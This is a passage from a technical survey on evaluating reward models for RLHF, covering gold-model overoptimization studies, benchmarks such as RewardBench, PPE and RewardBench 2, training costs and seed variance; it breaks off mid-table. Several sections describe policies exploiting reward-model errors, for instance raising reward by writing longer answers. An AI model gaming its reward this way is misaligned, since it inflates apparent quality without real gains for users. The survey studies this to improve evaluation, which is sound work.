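If optimizing for the gold model raises the score by 2 points and optimizing for the imitation raises it by 1.5, the ratio is 0.75, so the policy has lost a quarter of the attainable gain. The paper uses this ratio as its measure of regret, although higher values are better.

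Accuracy on RewardBench, a common benchmark of answer pairs, had a rank correlation with this ratio of 0.75 for best-of-N sampling and 0.61 for PPO. More accurate reward models therefore tended to produce better policies. But policies from reward models with similar accuracy could differ considerably, and picking the most accurate reward model did not reliably produce the best policy. For each gold model, the researchers ranked the policies and took the reciprocal of the rank of the policy trained on the most accurate reward model. The average for PPO was 0.52, close to the 0.50 that would result if that policy always came second.

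### Which prompts and answers to test on

Evidence is mixed on whether a reward model is best tested on the policy's own answers, the kind it will score in use. For PPO, test answers from the policy's starting model gave a correlation of 0.65, slightly above the 0.61 from RewardBench's original answers, which come from many models. For best-of-N sampling, they gave 0.64, well below the 0.75 from the original answers. Wen and colleagues conclude that sampling from the policy may be unnecessary.

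The quality of the test answers mattered more than their source. The most informative pairs were a middling answer and a poor one for best-of-N sampling, and a very good answer and a middling one for PPO. This is probably because PPO changes the policy more, so it comes to depend on how the reward model ranks answers that are better than the starting policy's usual ones.

The test prompts should also resemble the prompts the policy will be used on. Under best-of-N sampling, accuracy on math prompts correlated at 0.61 with performance on math, while accuracy on other kinds of prompt correlated at 0.24 to 0.34. This pattern disappeared under PPO, where the correlation between math accuracy and math performance was only 0.15. Wen and colleagues suggest that different kinds of prompt influence one another during PPO training. They also had GPT-4o reword test prompts, and as the share of reworded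 prompts grew, accuracy became a steadily worse predictor of performance under PPO.

Testing on five answers per prompt instead of two raised the correlation for accuracy slightly, from 0.635 to 0.656 under best-of-N sampling and from 0.642 to 0.671 under PPO. With a fixed total number of answers, using more answers per prompt generally worked better than using more prompts. This advantage shrank when the researchers fixed the number of human comparisons instead, and it disappeared for PPO.

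Calibration, which Gehrmann criticizes benchmarks for omitting, correlated only weakly with the outcome here, at 0.17 for best-of-N sampling and 0.06 for PPO. This makes sense for best-of-N sampling, because stretching or compressing the scores ruins calibration but never changes which answer scores highest.

### How equal accuracy can hide different regret

Accuracy gives every misordered pair the same weight, but optimization concentrates on the answers with the highest scores. Suppose a prompt has 100 equally likely answers, which form 4,950 pairs. Reward model A gives the worst answer the top score and ranks the other 99 correctly. It gets 99 pairs wrong, for an accuracy of 98.0%. Reward model B ranks the best 85 answers correctly and reverses the order of the worst 15. It gets 105 pairs wrong, for an accuracy of 97.9%. If a developer samples 32 different answers and keeps the one with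 the highest score, A selects the worst of the 100 answers 32% of the time. B always selects the best answer in the sample, since at least 17 of the 32 must come from the top 85.

Wen and colleagues also worked out what accuracy would imply if the only errors were independent, normally distributed noise. Let $\sigma_r$ be the standard deviation of the true scores and $\sigma$ that of the noise. Accuracy is then

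$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{\pi}\arctan\frac{\sigma_r}{\sigma},$$

where $\pi$ is the number 3.14, and each extra point of learned score brings $\sigma_r^2/(\sigma_r^2 + \sigma^2)$ points of true reward on average. An accuracy of 60% means that 10% of the apparent gain is real. At 75% the share is 50%, and at 90% it is 90%. In such a world accuracy would be all an evaluator needed.

Of the ten reward models, one was trained on unflipped labels and another on labels of which 15% were flipped. When the first served as the gold model, the gold score hardly fell as N increased. When the second did, the gold score fell noticeably for nearly all of the imitations, including some that were about as accurate as imitations of the first. Accuracy therefore couldn't have distinguished the reward models that led to overoptimization from those that did not.

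### Can a reward model be too accurate?

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF*, make the stronger claim that moderately accurate reward models produced better policies than the most accurate ones. Their policies were three small T5 language models that wrote long answers to factual questions. For each of three qualities (relevance, factuality and completeness), they saved reward models at different points in training and used each one to train policies with PPO. They then evaluated the finished policies with separate reward models. For every quality and policy size, the best result came from a reward model of intermediate accuracy.

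The design supports this only weakly. The judging models were hardly more accurate than the best of the reward models whose effects they were measuring, with 70% against 69% for relevance, 78% against 77% for factuality and 71% against 70% for completeness. The paper lists a single random seed, and it picks the best policy from many combinations of reward model and training length. With noisy results, the highest score can easily fall somewhere in the middle of the range by chance. Chen and colleagues list the single dataset, the T5 policies and the single reward model architecture as limitations.

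They suspect that the most accurate reward models had overfitted, and point to differences in the size and spread of the rewards. But these differences were inconsistent. The reward model that trained the best policy gave more variable rewards than the most accurate one for relevance and completeness, but less variable rewards for factuality.

The experiment better supports the modest conclusion that the most accurate reward model need not produce the best policy. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) cites several such observations. None of this gives developers a reason to prefer a less accurate reward model when they know nothing else about the candidates.

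### Benchmarks that track overoptimization

If accuracy on an ordinary benchmark is a weak guide, a better benchmark might help. In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025) compared 16 ways of building a mathematics benchmark. They used 14 published reward models rather than training imitations of a gold model. They judged the answers these models selected both by whether the final answer was correct and with a gold model, the reward model that had done best at selecting correct answers from 64 samples.

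For each reward model, they drew 1,024 answers to each of 500 problems and fitted Gao and colleagues' best-of-N curve twice, once to the true reward and once to the reward model's score. The *degree of overoptimization*, $\gamma$, measures how far the reward model's score overstates the gain. It is the area between the two curves divided by the area under the true one, so it is zero if the curves coincide. If the true reward follows $d(1 - 0.25d)$, the reward model's score follows $d$, and the curves run from $d = 0$ to $d = 2$, then $\gamma$ is 0.5, although the true reward only reaches its peak at $d = 2$. So $\gamma$ can be large before the true reward has begun to fall.

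Reward models with a low $\gamma$ tended to produce better policies, under both best-of-N sampling and PPO. But computing $\gamma$ requires scoring over 500,000 answers per reward model, so Kim and colleagues looked for small benchmarks that could predict it. The table gives $r^2$, the share of the variation in $\gamma$ explained by a linear fit to the benchmark score. For the table, they computed $\gamma$ from the correctness of answers by two policies, MetaMATH-Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

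| Correct answers | Wrong answers | Mistral | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 by a human | 1 by GPT-4 before RLHF | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| 1 by a human | 1 by a random model | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| 1 by a human, rewritten by GPT-4o | 1 by GPT-4 before RLHF | 0.18 | 0.12 |
| 1 by a human, rewritten by GPT-4o | 1 by a random model | 0.82 | 0.60 |
| 1 by a human, rewritten by GPT-4o | 3 by GPT-4o in different styles | 0.21 | 0.07 |
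| 1 by a human, rewritten by GPT-4o | 3 by random models | 0.92 | 0.74 |
| 1 by a human, rewritten by GPT-4o | 9 by random models | 0.94 | 0.80 |
| 3 by random models | 3 by random models | 0.94 | 0.84 |

The top row is the design of RewardBench's math section, and its scores are almost unrelated to $\gamma$. Kim and colleagues attribute this to differences between the two answers other than correctness. The human solutions averaged 219 tokens because their writers skipped steps, while step-by-step rewrites averaged 407. GPT-4's wrong answers were also wordy, so a reward model can pass by recognizing an answer's style without checking the mathematics. Replacing both answers raised $r^2$ from 0.03 to 0.82, but replacing only one helped little.

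Several comparisons per prompt are more reliable than one. When the wrong answers came from random models, $r^2$ was 0.82 with one comparison, 0.92 with three and 0.94 with nine. *Evaluating Robustness of Reward Models for Mathematical Reasoning*, an earlier project by members of the same group, had recommended these one-to-many comparisons.

The answers should also come from many different models. Three wrong answers that differed only in style gave an $r^2$ of 0.21, compared with 0.92 for three from different models. Taking wrong answers from a single other model also worked less well than choosing among models at random, and the result depended on the model. Using many models makes sense for a benchmark meant to serve many developers, because a reward model will have to score answers from policies its designers never saw.

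Kim and colleagues warn against designing a benchmark to predict $\gamma$ as closely as possible. The benchmarks that best predicted $\gamma$ were not the best at predicting the outcome of PPO. One had an $r^2$ near 0.9 for $\gamma$ but only 0.74 for PPO, while another design exceeded 0.83 for PPO. They plausibly attribute this to a difference between PPO and best-of-N sampling, which is used to compute $\gamma$. Best-of-N sampling needs only the top answer to be right, and the benchmarks that best predicted $\gamma$ counted a prompt as correct only if every correct answer outscored every wrong one. PPO also learns from the order of the other answers. They therefore recommend using $\gamma$ to check a benchmark, not as the goal of its design.

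The warning is sound in principle, but the numbers behind it are uncertain. The researchers had the resources for PPO runs with only ten reward models for one policy and nine for the other. With ten reward models, a 95% confidence interval around an $r^2$ of 0.74 runs from roughly 0.25 to 0.93, so the gap between 0.74 and 0.83 could be due to chance.

They also tested their design, which uses three correct and three wrong answers from different models, on code and safety. In both areas, it predicted the results of best-of-16 sampling better than the benchmarks RewardBench and RM-Bench did. For safety, though, the linear relationship was not statistically significant, and they used a language model's judgments of refusal and compliance as the ground truth.

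### Biases that the stand-in shares

All of these experiments measure agreement with a stand-in that has its own biases. If the gold model gives long answers higher scores, a reward model trained on its labels will too. Training will then produce longer answers, and both scores will rise even though a human reader might see no improvement. Gao and colleagues say their main limitation is that the design captures the gap between the reward model and the labels but not the gap between the labels and what people want. They add that the results may not transfer to real settings because reward models resemble one another.

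The resemblance is especially close in Wen and colleagues' experiment, where the gold model and its imitations share a base model and a training set and differ in their flipped labels. Random flips are also a mild kind of error. If a fifth of the labels are flipped at random, most comparisons are still correct, and more data will help a reward model recover the correct order. But a reward model trained on labels from annotators who consistently prefer confident falsehoods will learn that preference more precisely as data is added.

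A gold model can also make a reward model look worse than it is. The answers at the far end of an overoptimization curve are unusual, because policy training or a search over thousands of samples has selected them for high reward-model scores. They may be as far from the gold model's training data as from the reward model's, so part of the decline in the gold score could be the gold model's error. The early part of each curve is probably more trustworthy, because the answers there are still ordinary.

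Using models from different families reduces the overlap, as Aouad and colleagues did with a gold model based on Llama and learned reward models based on Qwen. An answer key avoids the problem for correctness. Kim and colleagues used both a gold model and an answer key, which provides a rare check on a stand-in. Their 16 designs ranked in much the same order whether they computed $\gamma$ from the gold model or from correct answers. But they had picked that gold model for its success at finding correct answers, which is possible only where a key exists. For open-ended writing, researchers have to go back to people, as some later benchmarks do by using human votes.

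## Full training runs: what a direct test costs and how noisy it is

A developer can also train a policy on a reward model and see how good the policy becomes. This needs no simulated true reward, but it takes at least one training run per reward model.

### What one run involves

Policy gradient training repeats a cycle of sampling answers, scoring them and updating the policy. Sampling is the slowest step, and it took more than 95% of the PPO training time for Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*. They trained Tülu 2, a 13-billion-parameter policy, on about 61,000 prompts in batches of 64, or roughly 950 updates. With a reward model of the same size, a run took three days on a size-256 pod of Google's TPUv3 chips. Training the reward model took about 10 more hours. DPO took 9 hours on the same dataset because it doesn't sample answers during training.

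Newer reasoning models write much longer answers. *Nemotron-Cascade* (Wang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes how Nvidia trained models with 8 and 14 billion parameters. The RLHF stage used GRPO and ran for about 800 steps, each with 128 prompts and 8 answers per prompt. A reward model with 72 billion parameters scored all of the roughly 819,000 answers. Each answer could be up to 12,000 tokens long, so the policy could write almost 10 billion tokens in one run.

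The developer then has to evaluate the trained policy. Automatically scored benchmarks are fairly cheap, but human judgments are not. For *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) collected 12,190 votes over six days to compare nine trained policies and three existing models. Each policy was in about 2,000 comparisons, but its rating still had a margin of error of about 10 points either way, and only 44 points separated the best of the nine from the worst.

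### A budget for five reward models

Suppose a developer wants to compare five reward models. Ivison and colleagues experimented with four values of the KL coefficient, and a fair comparison might try all four with each reward model. Three seeds would show how much the outcome varies by chance. (A seed is a number that fixes the random choices in a run, such as the order of the data.) Two starting policies would show whether the result holds for more than one. The total is

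$$5 \times 4 \times 3 \times 2 = 120 \text{ runs}.$$

At three days per run, this would occupy the pod for 360 days. At 10,000 GPU hours per run, the low end of the range for large-scale research runs, it would take 1.2 million GPU hours.

The developer could halve the number of runs to 60 by trying the four KL coefficients with one seed and repeating only the best setting with the other two. However, the chosen setting may have done best on the first seed by luck. With either approach, 30 policies would be left for the final evaluation. Comparing each policy about 2,000 times would take about 30,000 human votes, since each vote compares two policies.

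Faster training can also change the result. When Ivison and colleagues sampled answers to 512 prompts at a time instead of 64, training time fell from 60 hours to 12, and the policy's average benchmark score fell from 61.7 to 61.1. That 0.6-point loss is as large as the biggest gain this policy got from a better reward model.

### Better reward models, similar policies

Ivison and colleagues tried to improve their reward model by increasing its size from 13 to 70 billion parameters and by replacing its training data, the synthetic preference dataset UltraFeedback, with a larger mixture of datasets. They tested the four resulting reward models on RewardBench and in best-of-16 sampling, then used each one to train a policy with PPO.

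| Reward model | RewardBench | Best-of-16 | GSM8K after PPO | AlpacaEval 2 after PPO | Average after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13B, UltraFeedback | 61.0 | 56.9 | 53.0 | 26.1 | 62.2 |
| 13B, mixture | 79.8 | 58.3 | 51.0 | 25.7 | 61.6 |
| 70B, UltraFeedback | 73.6 | 61.1 | 58.0 | 26.7 | 62.8 |
| 70B, mixture | 73.9 | 60.6 | 51.5 | 31.6 | 61.8 |

GSM8K consists of grade-school math problems, and AlpacaEval 2 measures how often a language model judge prefers the policy's answers to a reference model's. The last column gives the average score across 11 benchmarks, which was 56.8 for the starting policy.

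All three attempted improvements beat the original reward model on both direct tests, by 13 to 19 points on RewardBench. Only one produced a policy with a higher average score, and that gain of 0.6 points came largely from GSM8K. The reward model with the highest RewardBench score produced the policy with the lowest average score. Ivison and colleagues concluded that turning a better reward model into a better policy is difficult.

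The four averages show no large gain, but their order is less certain. The paper reports an average of 62.2 in one table and 61.7 in another for what it describes as the same setup, and it doesn't explain the difference. If the difference comes from repeating the run, chance alone can produce nearly as large a gap as the best reward model did. The runs with 70-billion-parameter reward models also used a lower KL coefficient, 0.0325 instead of 0.05, so reward model size was not the only difference.

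### How much results vary between seeds

Other kinds of language model training give an idea of how much repeated runs differ. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) repeated one fine-tuning recipe, changing only the seed. The variation between runs was about twice the error usually reported for a benchmark score. The paper says its earlier comparisons had in effect assumed this variation was zero.

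In *ParetoRSI-Gym* (2026), AI agents ran the post-training of other language models. Most standard deviations across three seeds were between 1 and 3 points, but one reached 6.9 points on coding. *On-Policy Self-Training* (2026) found less variation with a small Gemma model, at most 1.2 points on any benchmark and 0.3 to 0.4 points on the average of several, where some of the random errors cancel. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) found that DPO generally made results less sensitive to the seed, although its effect on later GRPO training depended on the model and the metric.

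None of these experiments compared reward models, so a developer would have to measure the variation between seeds in their own setup. Suppose one reward model leads to policies that score 0.6 points higher on average than another's. If the standard deviation between seeds is 1 point, the developer needs about 45 runs per reward model for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. If it is 0.4 points, about eight runs per reward model are enough. The three seeds in the budget above would be enough only for larger differences.

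### Nemotron-Cascade's comparison

Wang and colleagues trained reward models of 7, 14, 32 and 72 billion parameters and used each to train the same policy, a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model. They evaluated the resulting policies on ArenaHard, a set of difficult user requests on which a language model judges the answers, and on a version with *style control*, which is meant to separate the substance of an answer from features such as its length.

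The 72-billion-parameter reward model led to the highest ArenaHard score under style control. The score of the policy trained with the 7-billion-parameter model depended heavily on whether style control was on. The training curves suggest that this was because the policy raised its reward by writing longer answers, whereas answer lengths were much more stable with the largest reward model. The largest reward model also led to about 3% higher accuracy than the smallest on AIME25, a set of competition math problems. The differences on coding were within 1%.

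This is better evidence for the value of large reward models than the 0.6-point gain in the earlier experiment, because the training curves show a specific failure that the larger model avoided. But the shared recipe may have disadvantaged the smaller reward models. It had no KL penalty and no limits on extreme rewards, and Wang and colleagues found elsewhere that their smallest reward model needed such measures for stable training. The difference might have been smaller if they had tuned the recipe for each reward model.

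Reward models with low RewardBench scores typically led to poor policies, but the one with the highest score did not necessarily lead to the best policy. In the comparison by size, the largest reward model did have both the highest RewardBench score, 95.2, and the best result on ArenaHard. The smallest scored 92.0, a difference that barely reflects its tendency to reward length. Wang and colleagues suspect that differences between scores above 90 mean little, and note that RLHF training adds variance of its own.

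### Choices that can change the verdict

A training choice affects a comparison of reward models only if it helps the policy trained with one reward model more than the policy trained with another. There is more evidence of this effect for some choices than for others.

Ivison and colleagues found that PPO beat DPO by 0.7 points on average across five preference datasets, and by 1.2 points on UltraFeedback. The choice of algorithm therefore affects the policy, but this result doesn't show that it changes how reward models rank. Their table offers some evidence that it does, since the smaller UltraFeedback reward model came last in best-of-16 sampling but second with PPO. However, the two rankings use averages over different benchmarks.

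There is more direct evidence that the **KL penalty** affects the result. When Ivison and colleagues weakened the penalty, the policy trained on the 13-billion-parameter UltraFeedback reward model became much worse, while the policy trained on the larger reward model performed best with a weaker penalty. An evaluator who used only a weak penalty would therefore overstate the larger model's advantage.

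The larger UltraFeedback reward model led the smaller one by 5 points on GSM8K when the training prompts came from UltraFeedback, but by only 2 points when they came from a mixture with more math and code. Changing the prompts had a far larger effect when the policy was based on the newer Llama 3 model, lowering the average score from 65.8 to 58.9. Most categories fell slightly or moderately, but reasoning fell from 60.8 to 40.6, so something may have gone wrong in that run. Wang and colleagues report that prompts unlike the reward model's training data often made training unstable or caused it to collapse.

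Developers save copies of the policy during training and must decide which to evaluate. In a long run by Ivison and colleagues, the policy was best at following checkable instructions after half a pass through the prompts and best at GSM8K after one pass, while its AlpacaEval 2 score was still improving after three passes. For *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) trained policies on 17 reward models and reported the best checkpoint found for each across several settings. This avoids penalizing a reward model for a bad stopping point, but the highest of several noisy scores tends to be too high, especially for a reward model that gets more attempts. Experiments with simulated true rewards suggest that the stopping point can also change how reward models rank, because they begin to fail at different points in training.

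**Length control.** When Wang and colleagues compared ways of stabilizing training with their 7-billion-parameter reward model, limiting extreme rewards raised the ArenaHard score from 48.7 to 50.8 without style control but lowered it from 46.6 to 45.8 with it. Such small differences could be noise. Their comparison of reward models provides stronger evidence, because the gap between the controlled and uncontrolled scores is large.

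The choice of benchmark for the final model can reverse the result of a direct test. Ivison and colleagues compared two 70-billion-parameter reward models, one trained on the mixture and one on UltraFeedback. The model trained with the first scored almost 5 points higher on AlpacaEval 2, while the model trained with the second scored 6.5 points higher on GSM8K. The RLHF stage in Nemotron-Cascade raised one 8-billion-parameter model's ArenaHard score by 20 points and lowered its score on IFEval, a test of checkable instructions, by 21. Ivison and colleagues also warn that their reward models were trained on GPT-4's preferences, so optimizing them more strongly can raise scores from a GPT-4 judge while other abilities decline.

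### Reward model or optimizer?

When a policy turns out badly, the reward model may not be the cause. Ivison and colleagues saw this when they tried to speed up PPO with larger batches. PPO trains a separate *value model* to predict the reward an unfinished answer will receive. They first computed its predictions only once per large batch, and training became severely unstable. They found that the value model was not learning fast enough to guide the policy. Recomputing its predictions more often fixed the problem without any change to the reward model.

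Wang and colleagues saw something similar with their smallest reward model. Under one recipe, the best checkpoint before training collapsed came at step 350. When they changed how the algorithm averaged its loss over tokens and answers, the best checkpoint moved to step 550. Limiting extreme rewards as well moved it to step 950. Someone who saw only the first run might have rejected the reward model as unusable. But its noisy scores did contribute to the problem, since Wang and colleagues made both changes to deal with them.

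The reward model's scores during training can narrow down the cause of a failed run. If they don't rise, the optimizer may have failed, or the reward model may score every answer almost the same. If they rise while the policy gets worse on other tests, the policy has probably exploited errors in the reward model, though a stronger KL penalty or an earlier stop might have prevented the damage.

To separate the effect of the reward model from the effect of the training settings, a test has to vary both. Suppose policies trained on reward model A score 60 with a weak KL penalty and 64 with a strong one, while policies trained on B score 63 and 62. A test with only the weak penalty would favor B by 3 points, but with the best setting for each, A wins by 1. Casper and colleagues warn that many training choices affect the outcome in this way. Testing each reward model at each setting multiplies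 the number of training runs by the number of settings.

### What nine trained policies can show

Checking whether a proxy task predicts the outcome of training also takes full training runs. Frick and colleagues used DPO to train one policy for each of nine reward models, and stopped at nine because of the cost. They report a correlation of 0.77 between scores on their benchmark and people's ratings of the policies.

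The Fisher transform gives a rough confidence interval for such a correlation. It converts the correlation $r$ into

$$z = \frac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1+r}{1-r},$$

which is approximately normally distributed with a standard error of $1/\sqrt{n-3}$ for $n$ observations. For $r = 0.77$, $z$ is 1.02, and with nine policies the standard error is $1/\sqrt{6}$, or 0.41. The 95% interval for $z$ extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from 0.22 to 1.82. Converted back to correlations, it runs from 0.22 to 0.95. The result is therefore compatible with a nearly useless benchmark and with an excellent one.

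If the correlation stayed at 0.77, narrowing the interval to about 0.1 either side would take 69 policies, each trained on a different reward model. More seeds for the same nine would make their ratings more precise but would not add new reward models.

The calculation assumes that the reward models are independent draws from the population of interest and that the two sets of scores are jointly normal. Neither assumption fully holds. Frick and colleagues chose popular reward models with high scores, and several came in pairs from the same developer, so the nine probably provide less information than nine unrelated models would. Some of their correlations also use rankings, which are not normally distributed. They examined many metrics and types of prompt, and highlighting a strong result among many tends to exaggerate it. Noise in the human ratings, by contrast, usually weakens a correlation.

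Ivison and colleagues report that a PPO run takes three days on their pod. At that rate, training 69 policies, with one seed and one setting for each reward model, would take 207 days.

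## Proxy tasks checked against trained policies

Full training runs take so much compute that developers mostly rely on proxy tasks, which test the reward model alone. Malik and colleagues scored 160 reward models on their benchmark in around 30 GPU hours, while a single PPO run took them 768 GPU hours (two days on 16 GPUs). But a proxy task is useful only if its scores predict how good the trained policy will be.

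RewardBench, released in 2024, was the first widely shared test of this kind. It has 2,985 prompts, each with a better and a worse answer, in four groups: chat, hard chat, safety and reasoning. Many of the chat pairs come from existing tests of language models. The coding pairs pair a working program with a buggy one, and the safety pairs test whether a reward model favors refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. According to Frick and colleagues, the RewardBench paper called for more research on how its scores relate to success in RLHF.

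### Votes and checkable answers

Frick and colleagues addressed that question with Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), which tests whether a reward model agrees with people and whether it can recognize correct answers.

To measure agreement with people, the researchers used 16,038 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors put a question to two anonymous language models and vote for the answer they prefer. The comparisons cover answers from 20 popular models and prompts in more than 100 languages. The researchers avoided labels from language model judges because such judges have their own biases. They also avoided wrong answers made by deliberately damaging good ones, since these may not resemble the mistakes a policy makes.

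To test how well reward models judge correctness, the researchers took 2,555 prompts from five benchmarks that a program can grade, covering general knowledge, mathematics, graduate-level science, programming and checkable instructions. Each prompt has 32 answers from the same language model, so a reward model can't pass by recognizing the style of a stronger model, the shortcut that Kim and colleagues found in RewardBench's math section. The researchers generally dropped prompts on which fewer than 10% or more than 90% of the answers were correct, since these are of little use for evaluating a reward model.

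They chose 32 answers partly to test for overoptimization. They state that picking the best of 32 moves the answers about as far from the original model as PPO does, but this is doubtful because Gao and colleagues, whom they cite, found that reinforcement learning needed a far larger KL divergence than best-of-N sampling.

PPE reports seven metrics for the human votes and five for correctness, across 12 domains. Both groups include ranking accuracy. The vote metrics also include two rank correlations, Spearman's and Kendall's, which compare how the reward model and the voters order the 20 language models. For correctness, PPE also measures the quality of the answer the reward model selects as the number of candidates rises from 1 to 32. On programming problems, many reward models began to choose worse answers as the number of candidates grew.

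### Nine policies and their ratings

To find out which of these metrics matter, Frick and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct separately with each of nine reward models. They sampled 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts, and each reward model scored all of them. The highest-scored answer to a prompt became the preferred answer in a DPO training pair, and the answer at a randomly chosen rank became the rejected one. They used the same ranks for all nine reward models. Visitors to Chatbot Arena then cast 12,190 votes comparing the policies, without knowing which was which.

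The table lists the nine reward models by the rating of the policy each one produced. The accuracy and rank correlation for votes are from PPE's subset of hard prompts.

| Reward model | Accuracy on votes (%) | Spearman correlation | Accuracy on correctness (%) | Policy's rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 66.6 | 0.93 | 69 | 1216 |
| Athene-RM-8B | 64.6 | 0.91 | 62 | 1209 |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 62.1 | 0.76 | 60 | 1204 |
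| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | 59.1 | 0.69 | 64 | 1200 |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 60.6 | 0.89 | 61 | 1189 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 62.4 | 0.88 | 61 | 1176 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 56.6 | 0.95 | 56 | 1173 |
| InternLM2-20B-Reward | 61.0 | 0.76 | 63 | 1173 |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 59.3 | 0.86 | 61 | 1172 |

Four of the nine reward models produced policies that rated slightly below the untrained policy, which had a rating of 1178. Their intervals overlap with the untrained policy's, so there is no good evidence that training made them worse. But a developer who had picked one of these four reward models would have paid for a training run without detectably improving the policy's rating from voters.

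The best result was a modest lead of 38 points, which on the usual scale for such ratings means winning about 55% of comparisons. Larger reward models did not reliably do better. The one with 340 billion parameters came last, and the 7-billion-parameter InternLM2 model beat the 20-billion-parameter version by 31 points.

### Which scores predicted the ratings

Accuracy on the human votes predicted the ratings best, with a correlation of 0.77, although the interval around that figure is very wide because there were only nine policies. The Spearman and Kendall correlations were almost unrelated to the ratings.

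A reward model can order language models well and still be a poor guide for training. Suppose voters prefer model A's answer to model B's in 60% of comparisons. If a reward model also scores A's answer higher in 60% of comparisons, but independently of the voters' choices, it will agree with them in $0.6 \times 0.6 + 0.4 \times 0.4 = 52\%$ of cases. It correctly ranks A above B but is barely better than chance at picking the answer voters preferred. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B is close to this case. On hard prompts, it ordered the 20 models almost exactly as voters did but agreed with them on only 57% of pairs, the lowest accuracy of the nine reward models.

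Training depends on individual answers, so ranking accuracy is the more natural test. LMArena's *A New Benchmark for Evaluating Reward Models and LLM Judges*, a summary of the same research for a wider audience, suggests using accuracy for choosing a reward model to train with and Spearman correlation for choosing a judge to rank language models. (A judge's accuracy also changes with the prompt it receives.)

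Accuracy on votes also has a weakness. On the hard prompts, a baseline called NaiveVerbosityModel, which as its name suggests goes by length, agreed with voters on 59.8% of pairs, more than three of the nine reward models did. On the correctness tests, the same baseline scored 46%, below chance. The two kinds of test are therefore useful together, even though the votes alone predicted the ratings better.

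They probably did so partly because the test resembled the outcome. The votes in PPE, the votes on the finished policies and most of the training prompts all came from Chatbot Arena. When Frick and colleagues adjusted the ratings for answer style, the votes in PPE became slightly less predictive, while the correctness tests predicted as well as before. A developer who cares more about correct answers than about visitors' approval might therefore prefer the correctness tests.

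The evidence for those tests is weak, though. The published accuracies, averaged over the five benchmarks, correlate with the ratings at about 0.60. Without Athene-RM-70B, which leads on both, the correlation falls to about 0.33. Mathematics was the most predictive benchmark. A reward model that judges correctness poorly can still produce a popular policy. InternLM2-7B-Reward preferred the correct program in only 44% of programming pairs, yet it produced the third-best policy.

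### The weakest domain

A reward model's weak areas seemed to matter more than its average performance. Frick and colleagues put the scores for six categories of prompt on a common scale, then summarized each reward model by its lowest score, or one near it, instead of its mean. This raised the correlation between accuracy and the ratings to as much as 0.80, and it raised the correlation for nearly every other metric too.

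They suggest that a policy can exploit any domain in which its reward model is weak. This is plausible for PPO but fits their experiment less well, because the DPO training pairs were fixed in advance and the policy could not search for new answers to exploit. A simpler explanation is that a reward model produces many bad labels in domains where it is weak. In any case, a rise from 0.77 to 0.80 is negligible with nine policies. The results for the other metrics come from the same nine policies, so the agreement between metrics is weaker evidence than it looks.

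### RewardBench among the top models

RewardBench scores correlated negatively with the ratings. Among these nine reward models, those with higher scores tended to produce less popular policies. This doesn't show that a low score is a good sign, because Frick and colleagues chose the nine from RewardBench's high performers, and over such a narrow range of scores a handful of policies can easily produce a correlation with the wrong sign. The selection also makes the comparison somewhat unfair to RewardBench, since nobody had picked the nine for high PPE scores.

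Developers may also have tuned their reward models to RewardBench. Malik and colleagues compared scores on RewardBench and its successor, and found that the two agreed less closely for other developers' models than for the team's own. They see this as a possible sign of such tuning.

### RewardBench 2

Malik and colleagues designed RewardBench 2 to be harder and to use new prompts. About 70% of its 1,865 prompts are previously unreleased questions that people had asked chatbots. They also checked the prompts for overlap with 20 common benchmarks. They object that PPE's correctness tests reuse prompts from benchmarks that developers later use to evaluate their policies, so a good result could partly reflect familiarity with the material.

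In five of the six domains, the reward model has to find the one right answer among four:

| Domain | Prompts | What separates the right answer from the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | No factual errors |
| Precise instruction following | 160 | Obeys a rule such as avoiding the letter "u" |
| Math | 183 | Correct result |
| Safety | 450 | Refuses where it should |
| Focus | 495 | Responds to the question asked |
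| Ties | 102 | Several answers are equally right |

RewardBench 2 uses four answers instead of two, which lowers the score expected from guessing and leaves more room to tell reward models apart. Leading reward models scored about 20 points lower on it than on the original RewardBench.

The researchers built each domain differently. For instruction following, all four answers to a prompt come from the same language model, so a reward model can't succeed by favoring the best model's answers without checking whether they follow the instruction. For factuality, they kept an item only if two language models agreed about which answers were accurate, which removed around 30% of the items. Each safety item pairs one refusal with three answers that comply. A reward model that always favored refusals would get all of these right, so the safety score doesn't measure excessive caution.

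The Ties domain tests more than ranking accuracy. For a request such as "Name a color of the rainbow," a reward model should score every correct color above every wrong one. The gap between right and wrong answers should also be larger than the gaps among right answers. Otherwise, training might push the policy toward always saying "green" as strongly as toward being correct. This partly answers Gehrmann's complaint that benchmarks ignore the sizes of the scores.

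### A strong result for best-of-N sampling

Malik and colleagues checked RewardBench 2 against best-of-N sampling with 113 reward models. They had Tülu 3 8B SFT, a model trained only to imitate good answers, write 16 answers to each prompt from seven benchmarks. Each reward model then picked one answer per prompt. Across the reward models, the average quality of the picks correlated at 0.87 with RewardBench 2 scores.

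With 113 reward models, the approximate 95% interval is 0.82 to 0.91, far narrower than nine policies can provide. Many of the 113 are variants of one another, however, so the true uncertainty is larger. The factuality domain predicted best overall. The math domain predicted mathematics and programming particularly well, while Focus and Ties were less predictive, probably because none of the seven benchmarks requires those skills.

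The choice of policy helped produce this result. The researchers also tried stronger models, such as Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, but so many of their 16 answers were correct that picking among them revealed little about the reward model. Choosing a weaker policy was therefore reasonable, but the result applies most clearly to policies whose answers vary a lot in quality. The benchmark will probably be less useful to developers with a strong policy and easy prompts.

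### What happened under PPO

The same team then trained Tülu 3 8B SFT by PPO with 17 reward models. They measured the average score on nine benchmarks, which was 54.1 before training.

| Reward models | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
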